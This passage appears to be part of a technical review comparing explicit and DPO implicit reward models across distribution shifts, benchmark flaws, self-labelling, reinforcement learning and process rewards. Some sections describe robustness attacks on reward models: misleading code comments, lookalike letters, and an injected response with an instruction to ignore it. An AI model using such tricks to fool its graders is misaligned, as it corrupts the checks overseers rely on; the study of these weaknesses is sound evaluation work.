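| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

### Paraphrases and translations

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was more accurate on the paraphrased responses in all 18 runs, so its lead there doesn't depend on one or two language models. On the French responses, it was more accurate in 13 runs and less accurate in 2, and in the other 3 the two approaches were within a point of each other.

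The more accurate approach does not always lose less accuracy on unfamiliar data, though. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, while translation into French lowered it by 10.7 and 3.0 points respectively. The implicit rewards started closer to 50%, so they had less accuracy to lose, but in French they also kept a larger share of their margin over chance (79%, against 58% for the explicit models). With paraphrases, the explicit models kept the larger share, 74% against 54%.

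The paraphrase results therefore support the claim that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording, but the translation results don't. Translation replaces nearly every word, so it should do the most harm to a reward that depends on exact wording. The explicit models stay ahead in French only because they were already far ahead on the original English.

Razin and colleagues answer that the original test set is already close to a token-level shift, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning and structure but use different words. If so, the 10.6-point gap on familiar chat already measures the effect of wording. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a gap on either familiar or reworded data would support it.

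### A flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs

The two largest gaps in the table are on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The explicit models lead by 47.3 points after training on RewardMATH, but the implicit ones lead by 22.4 points after training on UltraFeedback.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that the formatting of these pairs reveals which solution is correct. The chosen solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the rejected one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model that favours boxed answers could rank every pair correctly without checking any mathematics, and one that favours the heading could get every pair wrong. Razin and colleagues drew their 200 mathematics pairs from this subset.

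Two details suggest that the format affected the results. The explicit models trained on RewardMATH were more accurate on these unfamiliar pairs (98.8%) than on held-out RewardMATH pairs (97.1%). For the explicit models trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across seeds, the largest in the table. One would expect this if chat data gave them no consistent preference between boxes and headings, so that their preference varied by chance. Neither detail proves that format had an effect, since the pairs may just be easy. Swapping the two formats and scoring the same models again would show whether it did, without any new training.

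On the other mathematics test, RewardMATH, the two kinds of reward trained on UltraFeedback score almost the same, at 59.4% and 59.3%. The implicit rewards' lead in mathematics therefore comes entirely from the flawed pairs. Those pairs also account for three quarters of the lead in the domain-shift average, which falls from 9.9 points to just under 4 without them.

The result on these pairs also varies between language models. Razin and colleagues show accuracy for each language model only in bar charts, but they also report that the implicit reward won 14 of the 18 runs and the explicit model won 4. Each of the six language models had three runs, so the explicit model must have won at least one run on at least two of them.

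### Code is the firmest case for implicit rewards

On code, implicit rewards score 7.6 points higher than Bradley-Terry models after training on chat, and 13.6 points higher after training on mathematics. After chat training, they scored higher in 13 of 18 runs, and the gap was within a point in the other 5. After mathematics training, they scored higher in 16 of 18. This consistency makes it unlikely that the lead is due to chance in training, but all the runs used the same 200 pairs, so the gap could be a different size on other code.

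Code also accounts for all of the implicit rewards' small lead in the last row of the averages. On the four chat sets, the explicit models trained on RewardMATH are slightly ahead, by 0.9 to 3.4 points. This hardly matters in practice, because both kinds score below 50% on all four sets after training on a thousand pairs of mathematics solutions.

### Why did an earlier study find the opposite?

Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but their explicit model scored higher than the implicit one in RewardBench's Reasoning category (mathematics and code), 83.0% to 71.7%. The two experiments differ in nearly every setting. The accuracies below for Razin and colleagues are the means of their mathematics and code results.

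| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | The original Gemma-2B | Six newer ones, 1B to 8B |
| Preference pairs | About 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Passes over the data | Explicit 1, implicit 2 | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | Explicit 5 × 10⁻⁶, implicit 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both |
| β | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Test pairs | The Reasoning category | 200 on mathematics and 200 on code, none with a text over 512 tokens |
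| Explicit accuracy | 83.0 | 63.4 |
| Implicit accuracy | 71.7 | 78.4 |

(The figure of 100,000 is the one Lin and colleagues give alongside their training times. They list the full dataset at 340,000.)

The implicit rewards' scores differ by less than 7 points between the two experiments, while the explicit models' scores differ by almost 20. Most of the conflict therefore comes from the explicit models' scores, which are very unstable on this test.

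*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tests explicit models trained on a large collection called Unified-Feedback, starting from the same Gemma-2B and from a Mistral-7B. The models use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss or one of two common variants. One variant requires a minimum margin between the two rewards, and the other, label smoothing, penalises overconfident predictions. The table shows percentage accuracy on the Reasoning category.

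| Language model | Preference pairs | Ordinary loss | With a margin | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 400,000 | 65.3 | 72.5 | 77.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 40,000 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 60.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 400,000 | 69.5 | 64.8 | 72.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40,000 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 79.7 |

In the last row, a small change to the loss moves the score by up to 36 points. Lin and colleagues' results also vary widely in this category. Across their three training datasets, the explicit Gemma-2B model scored from 62.0% to 83.0%, and the implicit one only from 65.0% to 73.6%. With this much variation, an explicit model could easily beat the implicit reward in one experiment and lose to it in another, even if both experiments were done correctly.

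Lin and colleagues used about 50 times as many pairs, and explicit models may need that much chat data before they can judge other tasks. But in the experiments on Unified-Feedback, ten times as much data raised the Mistral model's score with the ordinary loss by 11.6 points and the Gemma model's by only 0.5. Lin and colleagues also don't report separate scores for mathematics and code. If their explicit model scored 83.0% because of the boxed answers, the two studies could still agree about code. If it was also better at code, the studies disagree on the strongest result in favour of implicit rewards.

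An experiment to decide this would train both kinds of reward model from the same language model on 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then test them on code and on mathematics pairs with the formats swapped. Zhou and Li's reasoning results, in which an explicit model did better, don't help here because their benchmark tests whether a model can pick the response with the requested style, not the correct solution.

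### Is a move from Reddit to news a domain shift?

The explicit model also did better when Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. They call this a prompt shift, but many researchers would call it a change of domain, since news differs from Reddit in subject and tone. If it is a change of domain, the result would count against the idea that implicit rewards hold up well in new domains.

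The shift from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news stories most closely resembles the ordinary UltraFeedback test set in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where the prompts and content are new but the kind of task is familiar. It isn't a domain shift in their sense, because the task is still summarisation, or a token-level shift, because a summary of a news story doesn't mean the same as any summary of a Reddit post. The explicit models also led on the UltraFeedback test set, so the two results are compatible.

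This is weak support, however, because nobody has said in advance how much a task must change before the other kind of reward model generalises better. If researchers classify a shift only after seeing which kind won, any result will fit the theory. A better test would be to measure how much the training and test responses overlap in vocabulary and how similar their hidden representations are, and then use those measurements to predict which kind will win.

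### No accepted explanation for the lead on code

Razin and colleagues' theory explains why implicit rewards should do worse when the wording changes, but not why they should do better on code. They say that other factors must be involved and leave the question to future research. No paper from 2026 appears to have answered it. *Reward Auditor*, a 2026 conference paper, covers both kinds of model, but it alters the text of existing pairs and doesn't compare how the models do when trained in one domain and tested in another.

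In their additional experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, an implicit reward trained without a reference model did as well as the explicit models under domain shift, or better. This counts against the explanation offered for the RM-Bench results, that the reference model gives implicit rewards their advantage.

The question-based model, whose reward is the probability of "Yes", scored 78.6% on code after training on UltraFeedback and 64.5% after training on RewardMATH. Both scores are slightly above the explicit model's and well below the implicit reward's. So the implicit reward seems to do better because it scores the response's own tokens as output, which is probably also why it is sensitive to wording.

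One possible reason is that the two programs in a code pair can be almost identical. In a Python example from Wu and colleagues, both programs build the same filtered list, but the faulty one returns the unfiltered list. If two programs begin with the same lines, the implicit reward's terms for those lines cancel, so the whole difference between the rewards comes from the first differing token onwards. An explicit model has to detect the same bug from the hidden representation at the last token, which may be nearly the same for both programs. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, the implicit reward's lead should be largest on the pairs that share the most text, which would be easy to check.

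### Leading explicit models are fragile too

Explicit models handle reworded text better than implicit ones, but still not reliably. For *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should leave the right ranking unchanged. They tested seven of the leading classifiers of December 2024 and three generative judges. The table shows the accuracy of four of the classifiers, in per cent, before and after some of the changes.

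| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 88 → 86 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 |
| Prompt and responses paraphrased | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 |
| Formats of mathematics answers swapped | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 |
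| Python code minified | 93 → 91 | 86 → 85 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 62 |
| Misleading comments in code | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 |

Paraphrasing lowers these four models' scores by 8 to 16 points, compared with 6.5 for Razin and colleagues' explicit models, although Wu and colleagues also paraphrased the prompts. Replacing letters with lookalikes, such as a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic "е", is invisible to a human reader but changes the tokens and brings InternLM2 close to guessing. An explicit model computes its hidden representation from tokens, so it has no protection against a change that makes familiar words unrecognisable.

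A deliberate attack adds misleading comments to the code, with "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the faulty one. The comments don't change what either program does, but three of the four models then score the faulty program higher most of the time.

Swapping the answer formats in the mathematics pairs lowers the scores of both Skywork models by about 20 points but doesn't lower InternLM2's. Some leading models therefore rely heavily on the format and others don't, which is another reason to distrust large gaps on those pairs. Leaderboard positions are also unstable, with the most accurate classifier losing first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

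*reWordBench* includes no DPO models, so it can't show whether accuracy would fall further with implicit rewards. It does show that using an explicit reward model doesn't ensure that rankings depend on meaning.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the problem. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every response in a chat dataset called HelpSteer2, then trained an explicit model with the loss

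(r(original) − human score)² + α × (r(original) − r(paraphrase))²

The first term fits the scores that annotators gave to single responses, so this is regression, not Bradley-Terry training. The second penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Here α is 10. The table compares the result with a model trained on the first term alone. The altered pairs include all the kinds of change in the benchmark, and accuracy is in per cent.

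| RewardBench section | Original pairs: standard | Original pairs: with penalty | Altered pairs: standard | Altered pairs: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

On Chat, the penalty shrinks the drop in accuracy between original and altered pairs from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points come from higher accuracy on the altered pairs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the original ones. On Safety, the penalty lowers accuracy on both.

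The benefit extends beyond paraphrases. On Chat, the average drop under all the other changes, such as typing errors, falls from 15.9 points to 8.3. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples only reduces the drop to 12.7 points.

The same penalty would work with an implicit reward, and it might help even more, because implicit rewards seem to have trouble with words that were not in their training responses and paraphrases would add many such words. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues tried the penalty with an implicit reward.

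### Protecting the hidden representations

Yang and colleagues (2024) address a different weakness in explicit models. The linear head of a new model has random weights, so the first training steps can distort the representations that the language model learned in pretraining. Freezing those representations doesn't solve the problem, because their frozen classifier was the least accurate model on familiar data, at 63.8%.

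Their method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the language model's final matrix next to the new reward head. Both read the same hidden representations, and training minimises

(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

The second term keeps the representations useful for generating text. It can be the DPO loss or an imitation loss that makes the chosen response more probable. The reward still comes from the explicit head. The table shows Gemma-2B's percentage accuracy on familiar pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two unfamiliar test sets.

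| Preference pairs | Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With DPO loss | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | With imitation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With DPO loss | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 40,000 | With imitation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With the imitation loss, training on 40,000 pairs gave better results on both unfamiliar test sets than ordinary training on 400,000. The gains on those sets range from 2.2 to 8.4 points. In Lin and colleagues' main experiment, explicit models outperformed implicit rewards by an average of 2.8 points. The test sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that how a developer trains an explicit model can matter as much as the choice between explicit and implicit.

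The method is less effective against rewording. *reWordBench* tests seven classifiers, two of them from the GRM family. Paraphrasing lowered the 3B GRM model's accuracy from 90% to 76%, about the same drop as for the other classifiers. The 8B model's accuracy fell from 92% to 58% when Wu and colleagues put the correct response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it.

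## Which works better when the reward is put to use?

Which reward works better depends on the use. When Lin and colleagues trained policies on labels from each kind of reward, the explicit reward model's labels gave clearly better results. Implicit rewards have done well when a model labels its own responses to familiar prompts, and they can score every token of a response even without step-by-step labels. A reward's ranking accuracy is a good guide to how well it will pick the best of several responses, but a poor guide to how well it will work for reinforcement learning.

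### Labelling new preference pairs

Iterative DPO makes new preference pairs from the policy's own responses. Lin and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Train a policy with DPO on an existing preference dataset.
2. Take either the implicit reward of that policy or an explicit reward model trained on the same dataset.
3. Sample eight responses from the current policy for each prompt in a new set.
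4. Score the responses, then mark the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
5. Train the policy with DPO on these new pairs, and return to step 3.

They started from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B and used UltraFeedback for the first two steps. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in per cent.

| Source of the labels | Original model | After plain DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
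|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Two rounds added 3.8 points with explicit labels and 1.0 with implicit ones, and nearly all of each gain came in the first round. This supports using a separate explicit model, but it is one experiment on one small language model, with no measure of how much the win rates vary between runs.

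### When a model labels its own responses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, got much larger gains from implicit labels. They started from Zephyr-7B-beta and a version of Llama-3-8B, both of which other developers had already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each round they sampled 16 responses per prompt, used the implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and trained on about 9,600 pairs.

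They also changed the basic procedure by subtracting a length penalty from the reward and, optionally, mixing in pairs from the original dataset to keep the policy from forgetting what it had learned from them. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. Zephyr started at 12.69 and Llama at 18.20.

| Further training | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 |
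|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs labelled by the implicit reward | 19.03 | 20.71 | 25.08 | 27.55 |
| New pairs labelled by prompting the model to act as a judge | 15.36 | 14.14 | 20.30 | 21.80 |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.40 | 4.96 | 20.22 | 21.04 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement comes from training on responses close to those the policy currently generates. It can't come from new information about preferences, because nobody supplied any. The implicit reward is high for responses that earlier training made more probable, so training on its labels pushes the policy further in the same direction. Chen and colleagues saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds. They chose β for each method by its score on AlpacaEval 2, so all the win rates in the table may be slightly too high.

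In a single round on Zephyr with no original pairs mixed in, the length penalty raised the win rate from 13.32% to 18.88%. Without it, the chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, and the policy learned to write longer answers. The researchers picked the penalty that brought this difference closest to zero, which left the chosen responses an average of 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones. Doubling the penalty cut responses to about a third of their length without the penalty, and the win rate fell to 14.40%. With the best penalty, making half the pairs original ones raised the win rate only from 18.88% to 19.03%.

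A preference for long responses may also partly explain the weak result for implicit labels in the Gemma experiment, which used no length penalty. One round of implicit labelling added 0.9 points, close to the 0.6 points that Zephyr gained without the penalty. The explicit labels had no penalty either, so this explanation holds only if the explicit model favoured long responses less. Repeating the Gemma experiment with a penalty on both rewards would test this explanation.

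Chen and colleagues also compared the labels directly, using GPT-4o to choose the better response in each of 500 pairs generated by Zephyr. Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs. An explicit model trained from the same starting point on the same dataset agreed on 62.4%, and an explicit model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. They trained the first explicit model with recommended settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. They measured only agreement, so the test doesn't show which labels would have produced the better policy.

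The difference in prompts is another likely reason for the conflict with Lin and colleagues. Chen and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train Zephyr's implicit reward, while the prompts in the Gemma experiment came from a different collection. An implicit reward may score its own policy's responses more accurately on familiar prompts than on new ones. Running the Zephyr experiment with new prompts would test this.

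### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so ranking accuracy should be a good guide to how well a reward model performs here.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 113 reward models' scores on a new benchmark matched how well they picked a language model's answers. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by people and not previously released. For most prompts, a reward model has to find the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers then had Tülu 3 8B, before any preference training, write 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge. They calculated the score Tülu would get with each reward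 model picking its answers. The correlation between that score and the reward model's own score on RewardBench 2 was 0.87.

A developer who wants a reward model for best-of-N selection can therefore choose mainly by accuracy, preferably measured on data like the responses the model will score. The evidence on accuracy under different distribution shifts applies directly to this choice.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide for reinforcement learning

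Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for the last step of RLHF. The policy again started as Tülu 3 8B without preference training, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Very low accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted a weaker policy, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that Tülu 3 8B reaches with DPO alone.

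The reward model's origin mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, as when a reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct was used to train a Tülu policy. They also dropped when the two were trained on different sets of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own language model. If they're right, an implicit reward has a practical advantage when the developer has already trained a DPO model from the same starting point as the policy. Nobody appears to have tested whether a mismatch hurts results equally with implicit rewards.

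Accuracy also leaves out how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a policy writes response A half the time and response B the other half, and A is better. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of A at a rate proportional to

0.5 × 0.5 × (r(A) − r(B))

If the rewards differ by 1, this is 0.25. If they differ by 0.01, it is 0.0025, so learning is a hundred times slower at first, even though both reward models rank the pair correctly.

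Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, generalise this to the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, since the same reward model can separate one policy's typical responses well and give nearly equal scores to another's. In a simplified setting where the policy can adjust each response's probability separately, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast.

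They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences. Five reward models trained on different mixtures of responses ranked the policy's own responses with 59% to 66% accuracy. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. It was 100% accurate, but when they put all the rewards on a common scale, its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The true reward rose much more slowly with this model than with the less accurate ones.

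After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, so it isn't a reason to prefer inaccurate rewards. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because the policy eventually exploits the reward model's errors.

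### Explicit models separate responses more

Razin and colleagues measured reward margins when they compared explicit and implicit rewards on six language models. They divided each margin by the standard deviation of that model's rewards on the same test set, so that a larger reward scale alone wouldn't produce a larger margin.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
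| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | In-distribution | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 1.667 | 1.035 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.755 | 0.604 |

The explicit models have the larger margin in every row, even where the implicit rewards are more accurate. A small margin on this scale means that much of the variation in the rewards is between prompts, which doesn't help a policy choose between responses to the same prompt. If the rewards are roughly normally distributed, a margin of 1.014 implies that about 81% of their variance is between responses to the same prompt, and a margin of 0.813 implies about 52%.

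But the effect on learning speed may be small. If reward variance is proportional to the square of the margin, the implicit reward's variance in the first row is about 64% of the explicit model's, and the minimum time in the theorem rises by only 16%. The actual slowdown could differ, because the theorem gives only a lower limit and the test responses didn't come from the policy being trained. Still, the estimate suggests that a difference in margins of this size needn't decide between the two approaches. Running reinforcement learning with both rewards from this experiment would be a much better test.

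### A reward for every token

An explicit reward model usually gives one score for a whole response. PPO assigns that score to the last token, so every earlier token gets only the penalty for moving away from the reference model. PPO has to estimate which of several hundred tokens made the response good or bad. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can give each token its own score.

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use these scores in a method called Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They first train a DPO model, then run PPO with a reward for each token of

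β₁ log( DPO model(token) / reference(token) ) − β₂ log( policy(token) / reference(token) )

where each probability depends on the text so far. The first part is the implicit reward and the second is the usual penalty. At the last token they add the score of a small explicit reward model with 1 billion parameters, which helps to prevent extremely long or short responses.

A search problem illustrates the advantage of token rewards. Suppose a response has ten tokens, each with two options. If only whole responses are scored, finding the best one can require trying all 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the token rewards are the log-probabilities of a strong language model that gives its best response a probability of at least 1/8, at most 16 tries are enough, because a low running total rules out every response that begins the same way. This assumes that the token rewards are exactly right, which a trained DPO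 model's are not.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with each method. The table shows win rates in per cent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Reward used for reinforcement learning | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO | Explicit, 8B | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | Implicit for each token, plus explicit, 1B | 27.00 | 20.3 |

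Zhong and colleagues also report that RTO matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. The 7.5-point gain over PPO is large, but it doesn't show that implicit rewards work better than explicit ones, because RTO uses both and also changes when the policy receives them.

If β₁ equals β₂ and RTO's reward includes no explicit score, the best policy is the DPO model itself, by the same derivation that produced DPO, so reinforcement learning would at best recover a model the developer already has. If β₁ is instead twice β₂, the best policy doubles every change that DPO made to the log-probabilities, apart from the rescaling that makes probabilities sum to one. RTO can therefore improve on DPO by exaggerating what DPO learned or by adding information from the explicit model.

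### Scoring reasoning steps without step labels

Token scores are especially attractive for long mathematical solutions, where one wrong step can ruin the answer. A process reward model scores each step, but training one usually requires step labels. People made the 800,000 step labels in one well-known dataset.

Implicit process reward models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, need only to know whether the final answer is correct. As Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, describe the method, training treats the sigmoid of the whole solution's implicit reward as the probability that the solution is correct:

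loss for a correct solution = −log σ(sum of the token rewards)

loss for an incorrect solution = −log(1 − σ(sum of the token rewards))

This replaces the Bradley-Terry loss, so the data don't have to come in pairs. A step's score is the sum of its token rewards. PRIME, a 2025 reinforcement learning method, keeps updating such a model on the policy's latest solutions while the policy trains. The new labels require only checking the solutions' final answers.

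The loss depends only on the total reward, so the step rewards can be wrong even when the loss is low. Suppose a correct solution has three steps and a total reward of 2. The step rewards could be 1, 1 and 0, or they could be 5, −4 and 1. The loss is 0.13 either way, but the second set marks a good step as a serious mistake. Other solutions in the training data limit the possibilities, but they don't guarantee that the model credits the right steps.

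Gao and colleagues fix this by training the model on every unfinished solution as well. Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) averages the token rewards up to each point and trains that average to predict whether the solution will end correctly. If three quarters of the solutions that share a beginning turn out correct, the loss for that beginning is lowest when the sigmoid of its average is 0.75. The full loss also contains a margin, which pushes the scores for successes and failures further apart. To reward a single token during reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues use the change in the unaveraged running total.

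The comparison covered four language models. The first table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the mistaken step in a mathematical solution. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and balances finding mistakes against avoiding false alarms. Q-RM is an explicit reward model that scores individual tokens and learns from pairs.

| Reward | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
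|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (Q-RM) | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| Implicit, trained with DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Implicit process reward model | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

The two older implicit rewards trail the explicit model at finding mistakes in ProcessBench on three of the four language models, by about 3 to 13 points. They stay within 2 points of it on all four in best-of-N selection, which uses only the score of the whole solution. The ProcessBench solutions had a different format from those in training, so the gap in finding mistakes could come from the format as well as from misplaced credit. IPVRM computes its reward from the same ratio of probabilities, yet it beats the explicit model by 6.7 points on Llama 3.2 1B and by less than a point on the other three. The training objective therefore explains much of the older methods'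 weakness at scoring steps.

The second table shows the policies' average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of mathematics problems after reinforcement learning. All the methods in the table except Q-RM also use a reward for a correct final answer.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
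| With implicit rewards from DPO | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| Explicit (Q-RM) | 13.7 | 33.4 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| With IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

The DPO rewards and PRIME each did better than the plain check of the final answer on two language models and worse on the other two. IPVRM did better than the check on all four, though only by 0.1 points on the largest Llama model. Q-RM used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so its row doesn't isolate the difference between explicit and implicit rewards.

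Another advantage of implicit rewards is that they can score tokens the policy could have written but didn't, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Gao and colleagues used these extra scores to update all the likely tokens at each position, which raised the IPVRM results by a further 0.1 to 1.4 points.

### Rewards for turns in a conversation

Token scores can also be noisy. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the rewards for words such as "with" and "please" rose and fell between training steps, even though the scored text stayed the same. Summing the token rewards over each conversation turn gave much steadier scores.

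Wang and colleagues also tried dividing the final outcome among the turns. If three turns have implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a softmax with a temperature of 1 gives them shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the whole conversation scored 0.8, the turns get 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. This keeps the scale of the rewards from drifting during training, as it otherwise did.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B to talk to a simulated user in three tasks. The table gives results for one of the three reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. It shows the share of mathematics problems solved, the overlap between a drafted document and the one the user wanted, and a score for medical diagnosis. Higher is better in every column.

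| Reward | Mathematics | Writing | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome for the whole conversation | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| PRIME, a reward for each token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| Sum for each turn | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Share of the outcome for each turn | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Summing over turns didn't help the policy solve more mathematics problems, although it cut the number of tokens by more than half. Dividing up the outcome helped in all three tasks. To check the scores, three people marked the best and worst turn in 32 conversations. The two turn-based methods matched 47 and 48 of these 64 choices, compared with about 16 for random picks. Gemini 3.0 Pro, prompted as a judge, matched 58. The learned scores are therefore meaningful but less reliable than those from a strong language model, though using such a model throughout training would be slow and expensive.

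### What each approach costs

A developer who has already trained a policy with DPO can use its implicit reward without further training, but would have to train an explicit reward model separately. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass over the data sometimes improves an explicit model, though it would double the compute needed for that training run.

The explicit model has the advantage in scoring, since only the implicit reward needs a second model. Training on a response takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it once, so one training pass over 100,000 pairs takes about as much as scoring 600,000 responses. If all the models are the same size, the explicit model therefore uses less computation overall after about 600,000 responses, or 75,000 prompts with eight responses each.

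The second model often adds less computing overhead than this suggests. In self-labelling, the policy has just written the responses, so a developer can save its log-probabilities and run only the reference model. In reinforcement learning, the reference model is usually already in memory for the KL penalty, so an implicit reward adds only one model, as a Bradley-Terry reward does. Zhong and colleagues put RTO's total computing requirements close to those of ordinary RLHF, even with its additional 1B reward model, because they also shrink the network that PPO uses to predict future rewards.

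An explicit reward model is also easier to replace with a smaller or larger one, because it can score the finished response as text. Token-level implicit rewards are simple to use only if the reward model and the policy tokenize text the same way.

Labelling often takes more resources than any other part of building process rewards. According to Wang and colleagues, estimating the value of each step by repeatedly completing the solution takes 8 to 10 times as many samples. Implicit process rewards require neither these repeated completions nor human step labels.

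### What open training recipes use

Open recipes have mostly used DPO to train policies and other kinds of reward to score responses. Tülu 3 trains its policy with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Nemotron-Cascade uses an explicit reward model for its RLHF stage. Razin and colleagues list Nemotron-4 340B among the projects that used reward models to label pairs for methods such as DPO, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 among those that used them to filter training data.

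For mathematics and code, a program can replace a learned reward for its main purpose, judging whether the answer is right. Gao and colleagues describe this kind of training as increasingly common, but it gives every token in a long solution the same credit. Implicit rewards then have a narrower use, which is to divide the credit for a known outcome among the steps that led to it.
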